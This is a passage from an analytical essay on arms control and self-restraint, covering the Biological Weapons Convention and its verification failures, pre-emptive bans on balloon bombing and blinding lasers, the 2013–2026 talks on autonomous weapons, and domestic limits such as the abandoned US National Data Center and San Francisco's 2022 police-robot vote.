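Britain's original 1968 proposal would also have allowed international investigations of suspicious research, which could have put outsiders inside laboratories. These measures fell short of a full inspection system, which the British thought could not work for biological weapons. But an investigation led by the Secretary-General would have avoided the Security Council veto, which Baruch had fought in 1946 and which can block any investigation under the Convention.

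The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors, and both superpowers wanted to continue defensive research, which is hard to distinguish from offensive research. The United States also had less reason than usual to insist on verification, because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1974, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975.

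### The Soviet programme

Along with Britain and the United States, the Soviet Union kept the treaty's official documents. It had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In the early 1970s, as diplomats were finishing the treaty, Soviet leaders decided to expand the work. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded them that Soviet biology was falling behind and that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. By 1974, before the treaty took effect, the government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines.

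Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. He said that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff at its height, and that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons nationwide. They worked on agents including plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

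Western governments learned of all this mainly through an accident and a defector. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Meselson, who had done much to get the weapons banned, studied the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city and proved it wrong. The team's map showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

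The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad until he escaped to Britain in 1989. He described a programme far larger than most Western analysts had imagined. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned up the sites and denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that Pasechnik was right. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That autumn Russia agreed to further visits, but disputes over access ended them within a few years, and foreigners have never inspected the main military laboratories.

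Many of the people running the Soviet programme seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. As a participant, he had some reason to make the programme sound less cynical. But Soviet officials had no way to check American laboratories, and it must have seemed odd to them that a great power would give up a working weapon for nothing.

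### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

The parties first tried to make up for the lack of verification by sharing information voluntarily. In 1986 they agreed to send each other annual reports on subjects such as their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added vaccine plants, defence programmes and past weapons work. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the record for a single year as of September 2025 was 113 reports, so about two in five parties sent none even in the best year. Nobody inspects the sites to check whether the reports are true.

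The discovery of the Soviet programme, and of another in Iraq, persuaded many governments that the ban needed strengthening. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created an inspectorate. The draft that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented in 2001 had three main tools. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have made some random visits to declared sites, and any party could have requested a short-notice investigation of a site it suspected.

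The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes to it would not help. That December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate altogether. It gave several reasons:

- The inspectors would not catch cheats, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a government could clean up or hide a small laboratory before anyone arrived.
- Visits could expose American work on defence against biological attack, and so show an enemy where that defence was weak.
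- Drug and biotechnology companies could lose trade secrets.
- Some states wanted to use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

The second reason is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal secrets that endanger it. This was a serious worry, but the United States also had awkward secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. American officials said all of this was defensive, but they would probably have been suspicious if another country had done the same in secret.

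Experience from the 1990s supports both sides of the argument over whether inspectors can catch cheats. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had more power to search than any protocol would have allowed, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely by showing that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. The visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 also learned a lot despite the clean-up, but Pasechnik had told them where to look.

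The protocol would probably have missed a small and careful programme. A programme with tens of thousands of staff and factories that could make anthrax by the tonne would have been much harder to hide for twenty years. The American objection was strongest against the claim that inspectors could prove every country was complying, and weaker against the hope that they would make large-scale cheating difficult. The United States did not offer another way to make such cheating difficult.

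### The working group in late 2026

For two decades after 2001, the parties mostly avoided the subject of verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to find measures to strengthen the Convention, including legally binding ones. The group covers seven topics. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

The group missed its first target. In December 2025 it could not agree on a final report, and its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, announced an extra session for February, as Richard Guthrie recounted in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). The annual meeting of all the parties opened the following Monday. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the governments could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The meeting was planned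 for three days but ended on the first.

The next year went better. By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, negotiators had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). But the group was further from success than that figure suggests, because the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until governments accept the whole report. Negotiators had also left several of the hardest questions to the end, including when decisions should need consensus and whether any verification measures should be legally binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states were still far apart on export controls. Some want easier access to materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale that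 might help someone make a weapon.

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also objected. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding", and it was the only country to oppose letting a new cooperation fund take money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

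The group's tenth session, the last its mandate allows, opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session that the Convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that artificial intelligence was making it easier to obtain the means to develop such weapons. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that the United States has proposed using AI to help monitor compliance.

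If the working group succeeds, the Convention will get a scientific advisory body and a scheme for cooperation, but no inspectors. The draft would only set up another group to discuss verification. The Convention has a permanent staff of four in Geneva, while the organisation that enforces the 1993 ban on chemical weapons has about 500. A conference in 2027 will decide what to do with whatever the group produces.

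### Judging the treaty

The Convention has 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), though SIPRI counts 190. The parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Kiribati was the latest to join, in May 2025. Israel has not signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

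Compliance is harder to judge because nobody checks it. The United States destroyed its arsenal, apart from the CIA's shellfish toxin. The Soviet Union broke the Convention on an enormous scale throughout its time as a party, and South Africa ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny. Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, and in 2022 asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, with three votes against and ten abstentions. Most members evidently did not believe the charge, but the Convention gave them no neutral way to show it was false.

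The rule itself has lasted more than fifty years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its founding powers, and the arrival of genetic engineering. No government today says that it has biological weapons or has a right to them. Nuclear powers, by contrast, openly discuss and modernise their arsenals.

Tucker argues that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by ending its own programme. Guthrie also thinks the Convention played a major part in preventing their spread. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, because revulsion against poison and disease is far older than 1972, and many governments would have left the weapons alone anyway if they were of little use to most armies. But the ban did at least change how cheats behaved. The Soviet Union had to disguise its programme as a medicines business,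 and Yeltsin disowned it when it came out, neither of which would have been necessary if such weapons had been a normal part of an arsenal.

Regis takes the opposite view, and calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". He argues that the honest side disarmed while the other built the largest biological arsenal in history under cover of a treaty. He is right about the Soviet side, but Nixon had given up American biological weapons two years before the treaty was written, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet good faith, so the treaty did not disarm the United States. The Soviet Union also never gained much of an advantage in the Cold War from its biological weapons, because an attack on the United States would still have risked nuclear retaliation. A country without nuclear weapons would have been in a much worse position if it had disarmed and its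 neighbour had cheated.

The charge that the treaty helped the Soviet Union hide its cheating is more convincing. Soviet diplomats could point to their government's signature when anyone asked about Sverdlovsk, and other parties had no right to inspect the site. The lack of inspection also hurt the United States in a way that Regis's argument leaves out. The United States had given up its weapons but could not prove this to the Soviet officials who used supposed American cheating to justify their own.

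## Bans agreed before a weapon is in service

States agree to a pre-emptive ban before any army has the weapon in routine service, so they give up something they might have had. Inventors may already have built and tested the weapon, and someone may even have used it a few times. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, obliged states that had germ weapons to destroy them.

States have rarely agreed to ban a weapon before it was in service. In 1899 they banned dropping explosives from balloons, and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people. Since 2013 diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to work on rules until 2028, but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

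### Why ban a weapon early?

A government that has never deployed a weapon has no arsenal to destroy, no military service that depends on the weapon, no officers who have built careers around it, and no factories to close. An early ban also avoids the kind of dispute Baruch and Gromyko had over who should give something up first, because if neither side has the weapon, both can accept the same rule on the same day. Human Rights Watch (2016), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, wanted states to agree to one before the technology entered their arsenals.

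Critics usually object that states accept such bans only for weapons they do not want. An army will press its government to refuse a ban on a weapon it expects to win battles, but has nothing to lose if the weapon seems to be of little use. Every state could therefore obey a ban that has prevented nothing. Governments also cannot be sure how a weapon that is still changing will turn out, so they have reason to limit what they agree to. The balloon ban, for example, had a short term, and the laser ban is worded very narrowly.

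### Balloons, 1899

The Russian government suggested the balloon ban in December 1898, in its proposed programme for the first Hague Peace Conference. Armies had already used balloons on a small scale, and people were speculating about what aircraft might do in future wars, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, an entry on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu.

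The ban's official text, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". It therefore applied to aeroplanes, four years before the Wright brothers flew one. But it lasted only five years and bound its parties only in wars among themselves. If a state outside the agreement joined such a war, the ban stopped applying to everyone in the war.

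The five-year ban expired on 4 September 1905. By then flight was improving, and according to lagen.nu, many states, especially the great powers, had become more hesitant about a ban. The second Hague conference renewed the ban in 1907 until the close of a third conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force.

The renewal was weaker than it looked because the states most likely to build bombers did not join. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, although Russia had originally suggested the ban. The Dutch government's list of parties to the *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows that Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria signed but never ratified. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya. Both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War,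 and the declaration did not apply because Germany and France were not parties.

This case fits the objection well. States accepted the ban when aircraft could do little damage, and the main military powers dropped it once aircraft looked useful. The first ban had expired, so they did not have to break a promise.

A permanent ban might not have worked much better. The same conference placed a ban with no time limit on projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the wording did not cover, and both sides later fired gas shells.

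### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and train soldiers, and some were developing lasers to attack the human eye. The United States had worked on tactical laser weapons since at least the mid-1970s and strenuously resisted any restriction on them until late 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, warned that manufacturers were about to make and export large numbers of blinding lasers, each costing no more than an ordinary rifle.

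States banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, at the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and the ban became the fourth.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, explains why states agreed to ban blinding lasers. One reason was that rich countries would not have the weapon to themselves for long. Experts convened by the Red Cross in 1991 thought these countries' lead would last 20 or 30 years at most. The lasers would be cheap and easy to carry, so terrorists and criminals would probably get them too. This helped persuade armies that they would be safer if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did.

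The other reason was disgust. The Red Cross publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the European Parliament called deliberate blinding abhorrent. Human Rights Watch may give public feeling too much credit, because it had lobbied for the ban. The argument about spread is better evidence of what armies thought, because it appealed directly to their interests.

Armies also had a substitute in the dazzler, a laser that blinds someone temporarily. The law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that a dazzler can often do the same job as a laser that blinds permanently. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq.

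The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, either as their sole combat function or as one of several. Parties may not use or transfer these lasers, but the protocol does not stop them from developing or stockpiling such weapons. It also allows lasers that blind people by accident while being used for something else, so armies could keep the rangefinders and guidance systems they already relied on. Crootof called it "morally bizarre" that an army may still use a laser to kill a soldier, but not one designed to blind him permanently.

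Just Security, a website on law and security, published a broader criticism of bans on named technologies, which is that the reasons for a ban can become outdated while the ban remains. For example, the Red Cross had argued that most wounded soldiers recover while a soldier blinded by a laser never would, but doctors are getting better at treating blindness. The criticism is correct, although a treatment available in a good hospital would not help many soldiers blinded in a war.

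According to Crootof, as of 2015 no party had broken the protocol on blinding lasers, and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. That makes this the most successful ban on a new weapon. It is also evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that states give up only weapons they do not want, because the United States had spent some twenty years developing laser weapons and had fought restrictions on them. The ban is still consistent with a milder form, that states will give up a weapon they want if they can achieve most of the same effects another way.

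### Is the laser ban a good precedent?

Campaigners hoped to repeat this success with autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published the report *Losing Humanity*, which started the first wide public debate on the subject, according to *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in April 2013 and was soon a coalition of about 50 organisations, modelled on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

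*Precedent for Preemption* argued that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised the same fears. It said autonomous weapons could spread quickly because they would need no rare materials, and would suit abusive rulers because robots do not mutiny. A weapons treaty would only partly address the danger from abusive rulers, since such treaties generally do not cover riots and other internal disturbances. The paper called on states to begin formal negotiations at the end of 2016 and finish a ban within one or two years.

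Crootof replied that the two weapons have little in common. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by the law professor Sean Watts, and found only one factor that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, the strength of the public campaign. Her main contrasts were these:

| | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Useful, but dazzlers could often replace them | Can react faster than people and go where people would die |
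| What states would give up | One well-understood effect | A new and unpredictable range of abilities |
| Where the ban would start | At lasers designed to blind permanently | No agreed line between "fully" autonomous weapons and those in service |
| Use before a ban | None in combat | Some already in use |

She added that breaches would be very hard to detect, because an observer often cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

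Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have changed it much, and took this as a stronger reason for a ban. Crootof rightly objected that the memorandum did not address how this difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. The greater danger is a reason to want a ban, but the military advantage that creates it also makes a ban harder to get.

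Still, the laser ban offers campaigners a lesson in how to draft a ban on autonomous weapons. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). A ban on targeting people would be clearer than a ban on autonomy in general, and it would leave armies free to use automatic guns that shoot down missiles, much as the laser protocol let them keep their rangefinders. But it would not solve the problem of detection, and many armies may want drones that hunt soldiers.

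Crootof favoured regulation over a ban. She proposed a new treaty with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the weapons or, failing that, a formal expert group under the existing convention.

### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, with informal meetings of experts. They later set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as Crootof and Human Rights Watch had recommended.

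The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, as the working group on biological weapons does, so any one of them can block a decision. The same convention produced the ban on blinding laser weapons, but only after the United States dropped its opposition.

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let work continue without settling whether the result would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair then produced a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions.

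The next step was a mandate to negotiate. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Later that month, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

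The United States preferred voluntary guidelines. It argued that the existing laws of war provided a framework, and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel opposed binding rules too. The Red Cross disagreed with all three, saying that existing law does not deal well enough with the particular risks of these weapons. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the question of binding rules open, according to a campaigner quoted in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

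Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The campaign counted 130 states worldwide, which must include some outside the convention. Both figures far exceed the dozen or so opponents, but under the consensus rule any one opponent could block an agreement.

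### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda and objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how negotiators then spent the week arguing over a few words. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but news agencies also reported the Russian opposition and the weakening of the text.

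| Text | What states would do | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

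Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations.

The states adopted the last version before dawn on Saturday. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The parties will decide only after the drafting is finished, again by consensus, so the United States and Russia could each block a binding protocol then too.

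### How far were the weapons already in use?

Whether autonomous weapons are already in service depends on the definition. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons were already in use. Human Rights Watch meant weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". Crootof meant any system that can choose and attack targets independently. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that a broad definition includes missiles that home in on radar, automatic defences against incoming missiles, and many loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking. By that definition, a pre-emptive ban was impossible well before the talks began.

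Activists said that by November 2026 drones that decide for themselves whom to kill had struck targets in a few conflicts, but that no army had introduced them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous technology, pointed to media reports of early use in Ukraine. Semi-autonomous weapons, which people still controlled from a distance, were much more common. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that armed forces had used them in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

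On this evidence, the weapons that worry campaigners most had been used but were not yet in routine deployment, so a ban could still have been pre-emptive, though only just. Little more was needed to reach that stage. An army that already flies armed drones with target-recognition software can make them autonomous without a new weapon if it stops requiring a person to approve each strike.

### A step forward or a missed window?

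The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and said it showed that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry stressed that states had agreed "to begin drafting an instrument" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

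The diplomat had a point, since the conference could have ended with no mandate, or with the five years of non-binding talks that the United States wanted. The expert group now has a deadline and a fairly advanced draft, and the mandate does not rule out a treaty.

Critics thought the delay mattered more. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the result. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group on biological weapons, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expected the weapons to spread in the meantime, because individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of them.

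The critics' case is stronger. The 2023 mandate already called for elements of an instrument, so moving to a whole instrument is a small advance, and the states that blocked a treaty gave up nothing. An early ban may still be possible, because few armies depend on these weapons. But a treaty concluded in 2028 or later may well require armies to give up weapons they already use routinely, and it would then lose the main advantage of an early ban.

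Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no opponent could block them. States did this successfully with anti-personnel mines. After a review conference of the same convention failed to agree on a ban in May 1996, a group of states concluded their own the following year, the Ottawa Convention, without the United States or Russia. But several eastern European countries have recently moved to leave that treaty or considered leaving. *The Law and LAWS*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, takes this as proof that a weapon's usefulness can outweigh humanitarian limits.

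A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start with the states that want these weapons least, though it might still put some pressure on the others. Human Rights Watch thinks the stigma created by the ban on blinding lasers helped restrain even countries that never joined it, but those countries could use dazzlers, which impair vision only temporarily. No one has yet offered armies a comparable substitute for a drone that keeps attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link.

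## Limits governments set on their own police and surveillance

A government can limit its own police without foreign consent, just as it can put nuclear weapons under civilian control, so these limits avoid the obstacle that has held up the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. But because the government is restraining itself, it can rewrite the rules, interpret them in its own favor or fail to enforce them, and other countries have little reason to object.

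Courts, legislatures, regulators and voters have to do the work that foreign inspectors do under a treaty. In some ways they are better placed to do it, since a judge can order a police force to hand over documents and a council can refuse to pay for equipment. They also face less of the transparency-security trade-off, because a judge can examine police files in private without revealing anything to an enemy. But they have to know what the police own and be independent enough to refuse police requests.

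That independence is possible because a government is made up of several bodies. Congress fought the President's budget office over a national data centre in the 1960s, San Francisco's elected board overruled the city's police in 2022, and the European Union has restricted the police of its member states.

### What weapons treaties leave to the police

Domestic limits matter more because weapons treaties often leave policing out. In Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lagen.nu reproduces, states promise "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". These agents are mainly tear gases, whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. But Article II, in the text published by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, lists "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the purposes the treaty does not prohibit. An army that fires tear gas into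 an enemy trench therefore breaks the treaty, while a police force that fires the same gas at a crowd may not.

There is a reasonable argument for treating tear gas differently in war and in policing. Soldiers attacked with gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something deadly, and may retaliate with something worse. A crowd cannot retaliate with nerve gas, and police without tear gas may use clubs or guns instead.

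But the treaty does not define "law enforcement". On one reading, states must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control but not those they hold for other police work. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* warns that the lines between law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict may blur. The United States has also kept some military uses of tear gas. According to Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020), a 1975 order permits these uses, and its list of permitted situations is not exhaustive. The Senate attached a condition to the treaty that stops any president from changing the order, the paper adds.

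The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the ban on blinding lasers, does not apply to "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence", because these are not armed conflicts (text on lagen.nu). States extended the convention to internal wars in December 2001, as UN News reported in *Countries extend treaty on conventional weapons to cover internal wars* (2001), but they left riots out. The government facing the unrest is usually the first to decide whether it is a riot or a war.

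A protocol on autonomous weapons would have the same gap unless states gave it a wider scope. Otherwise, only domestic or regional law would stop a government from sending an armed robot against protesters.

### The National Data Center, 1965 to 1974

In April 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended that the US government create a national data centre. Twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often did not know what they contained. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013), a history written at the Census Bureau, the new centre would gather the tapes, make them compatible and produce statistics from them.

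The Bureau of the Budget, which also coordinated federal statistics, liked the idea. It hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, who concluded that the greatest need was to link records held in different files. Linking records was useful for studying poverty or employment, but it alarmed people because a computer that can match someone's tax and health records for a statistician can also match them for a detective.

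Keeping personal records on computers was already routine. By checking its 1950 results against tax and social security records, the Census Bureau had shown that records could be connected across agencies. A single file on every American was still only an idea, though a credible one.

The centre's opponents looked further ahead than its designers. Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, who held hearings in July 1966, accepted that the planners did not intend to compile dossiers, but worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". He expected pressure to add tax, credit, health, school and police records. Time reported that he and others regarded the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". The writer Vance Packard told the hearing that if Big Brother came to America, he might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather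 than someone greedy for power.

In a sermon that September, Michael Hamilton, a canon at Washington Cathedral, raised a possibility closer to robotic enforcement. He granted that the government meant well and that engineers could build in safeguards, but asked what would happen if a tyrant gained control of the files and dismantled the safeguards. He still thought the country should go ahead cautiously.

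The supporters had thought carefully about the benefits but very little about misuse. At the hearings they could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling files on individuals. Newspapers across the country attacked the plan, and citizens wrote to Congress and the President. Dunn wrote to colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off", and later called his brief treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

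The Bureau of the Budget gave up its plan for the centre in stages. In 1967 it promised that the centre would hold only samples and summaries. It drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it in Congress. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until experts had worked out how to protect privacy, and by 1970 the bureau had stopped planning it.

Public opposition seems to have been the main reason the government gave up the centre, but it was also easy to give up because no agency relied on it and its strongest supporters were researchers. The Census Bureau doubted that it would work. In January 1967 it told its advisers that the technology of the time could not match most government statistical records, and that matching the rest would be very expensive.

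The controversy had a larger effect on the records the government already held. A Senate survey in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files. A second Senate study, begun in 1971, counted 858 data banks, although agencies evaded and delayed its requests and some never replied. Kraus traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to concern about such records, though the Watergate scandal must have helped. The Act gave people a right to see and correct many of the records that federal agencies kept on them. It also barred agencies from disclosing those records without consent, with exceptions that included any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected them.

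The government did not build the single data centre, but agencies linked their databases anyway. In 1968 *Look* magazine pointed out that agencies able to match one another's data already had a data centre in practice. Two years later Gallagher complained that less ambitious versions were in operation, including an army data bank on the protest activities of American organisations. The army's files were much closer to a coercive technology than anything Ruggles had proposed, yet the army built them while Congress was fighting the statisticians' plan.

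In 1988 Congress passed a law that regulated the matching of records without forbidding it. Congress added that nothing in the law authorised "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals". By 2010 the budget office was strongly encouraging agencies to share valuable data while protecting privacy. The limit on a single central store lasted for decades, but the looser restrictions on linking records had left agencies a good deal of freedom to do so from the start.

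### San Francisco's police robots, 2022

San Francisco voted on lethal police robots because of a California law, AB 481. The law required every police force to list the equipment it owned that counted as military and say what it was for, according to *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (Symon, 2022). The city's police had 17 robots, according to *San Francisco lawmakers vote to ban killer robots in drastic U-turn* (Levin, 2022). The equipment policy the police proposed would have let them use the robots to kill.

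On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's elected council, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy on the police's use of remote-controlled robots. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) described the policy as permission to use potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances to save lives. The police chief, William Scott, called this option a last resort. The police said they did not plan to put guns on the robots but wanted to be able to attach explosives, according to Newser's *SF Police Can Now Use Killer Robots* (2022).

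Dallas police had already used a robot to kill a man in 2016. San Francisco had robots but did not routinely use them to kill. The robots were remote-controlled, so an officer would still have decided whom to attack. A ban would preserve that officer's chance to refuse only in the sense that nobody could order the attack.

The vote caused a week of protests. Dean Preston, the supervisor who led the opposition, pointed out in *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* (Preston, 2022) that American police had killed more people than in any other year on record. He wanted the city to reduce police use of force and opposed giving officers new ways to kill. Several supervisors joined the protesters. Gordon Mar changed his position and said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco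 Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

On 6 December 2022, seven days after the first vote, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors unanimously banned the police from using robots to kill. *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that the board also sent the question back to a committee, so the board could still allow such force in some cases later.

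The best argument against the reversal is that a robot can go where an officer would probably be shot. One critic, quoted by Symon, accused the supervisors of not caring whether officers' lives were at risk. Concern for officers' safety is fair in a standoff like the one in Dallas. But Mar objected because of what other cities would do with the precedent, and the critics did not really answer that objection by describing an extreme case.

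The board could act so quickly because its police did not depend on lethal robots, it answered directly to local voters, and it did not have to persuade another city to move first. The listing requirement was probably just as important. Without it, the police might have kept the robots for years before anyone outside the department asked whether officers could use them to kill.

The police would have given up little by obeying the ban, since they had expected to use this power only in extraordinary circumstances. They also kept all 17 robots. The ban restricted one use of them, and a majority of the same board could restore that use with another vote.

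### Live facial recognition in the European Union

The European Union's limit is broader and harder to repeal, but it contains more exceptions. Its AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition, which scans people's faces as they pass a camera and checks them against a database. Some police forces already used facial recognition routinely, which is why American cities had begun banning it in 2019. The European rule was therefore an attempt to stop a particular use of an existing technology from spreading.

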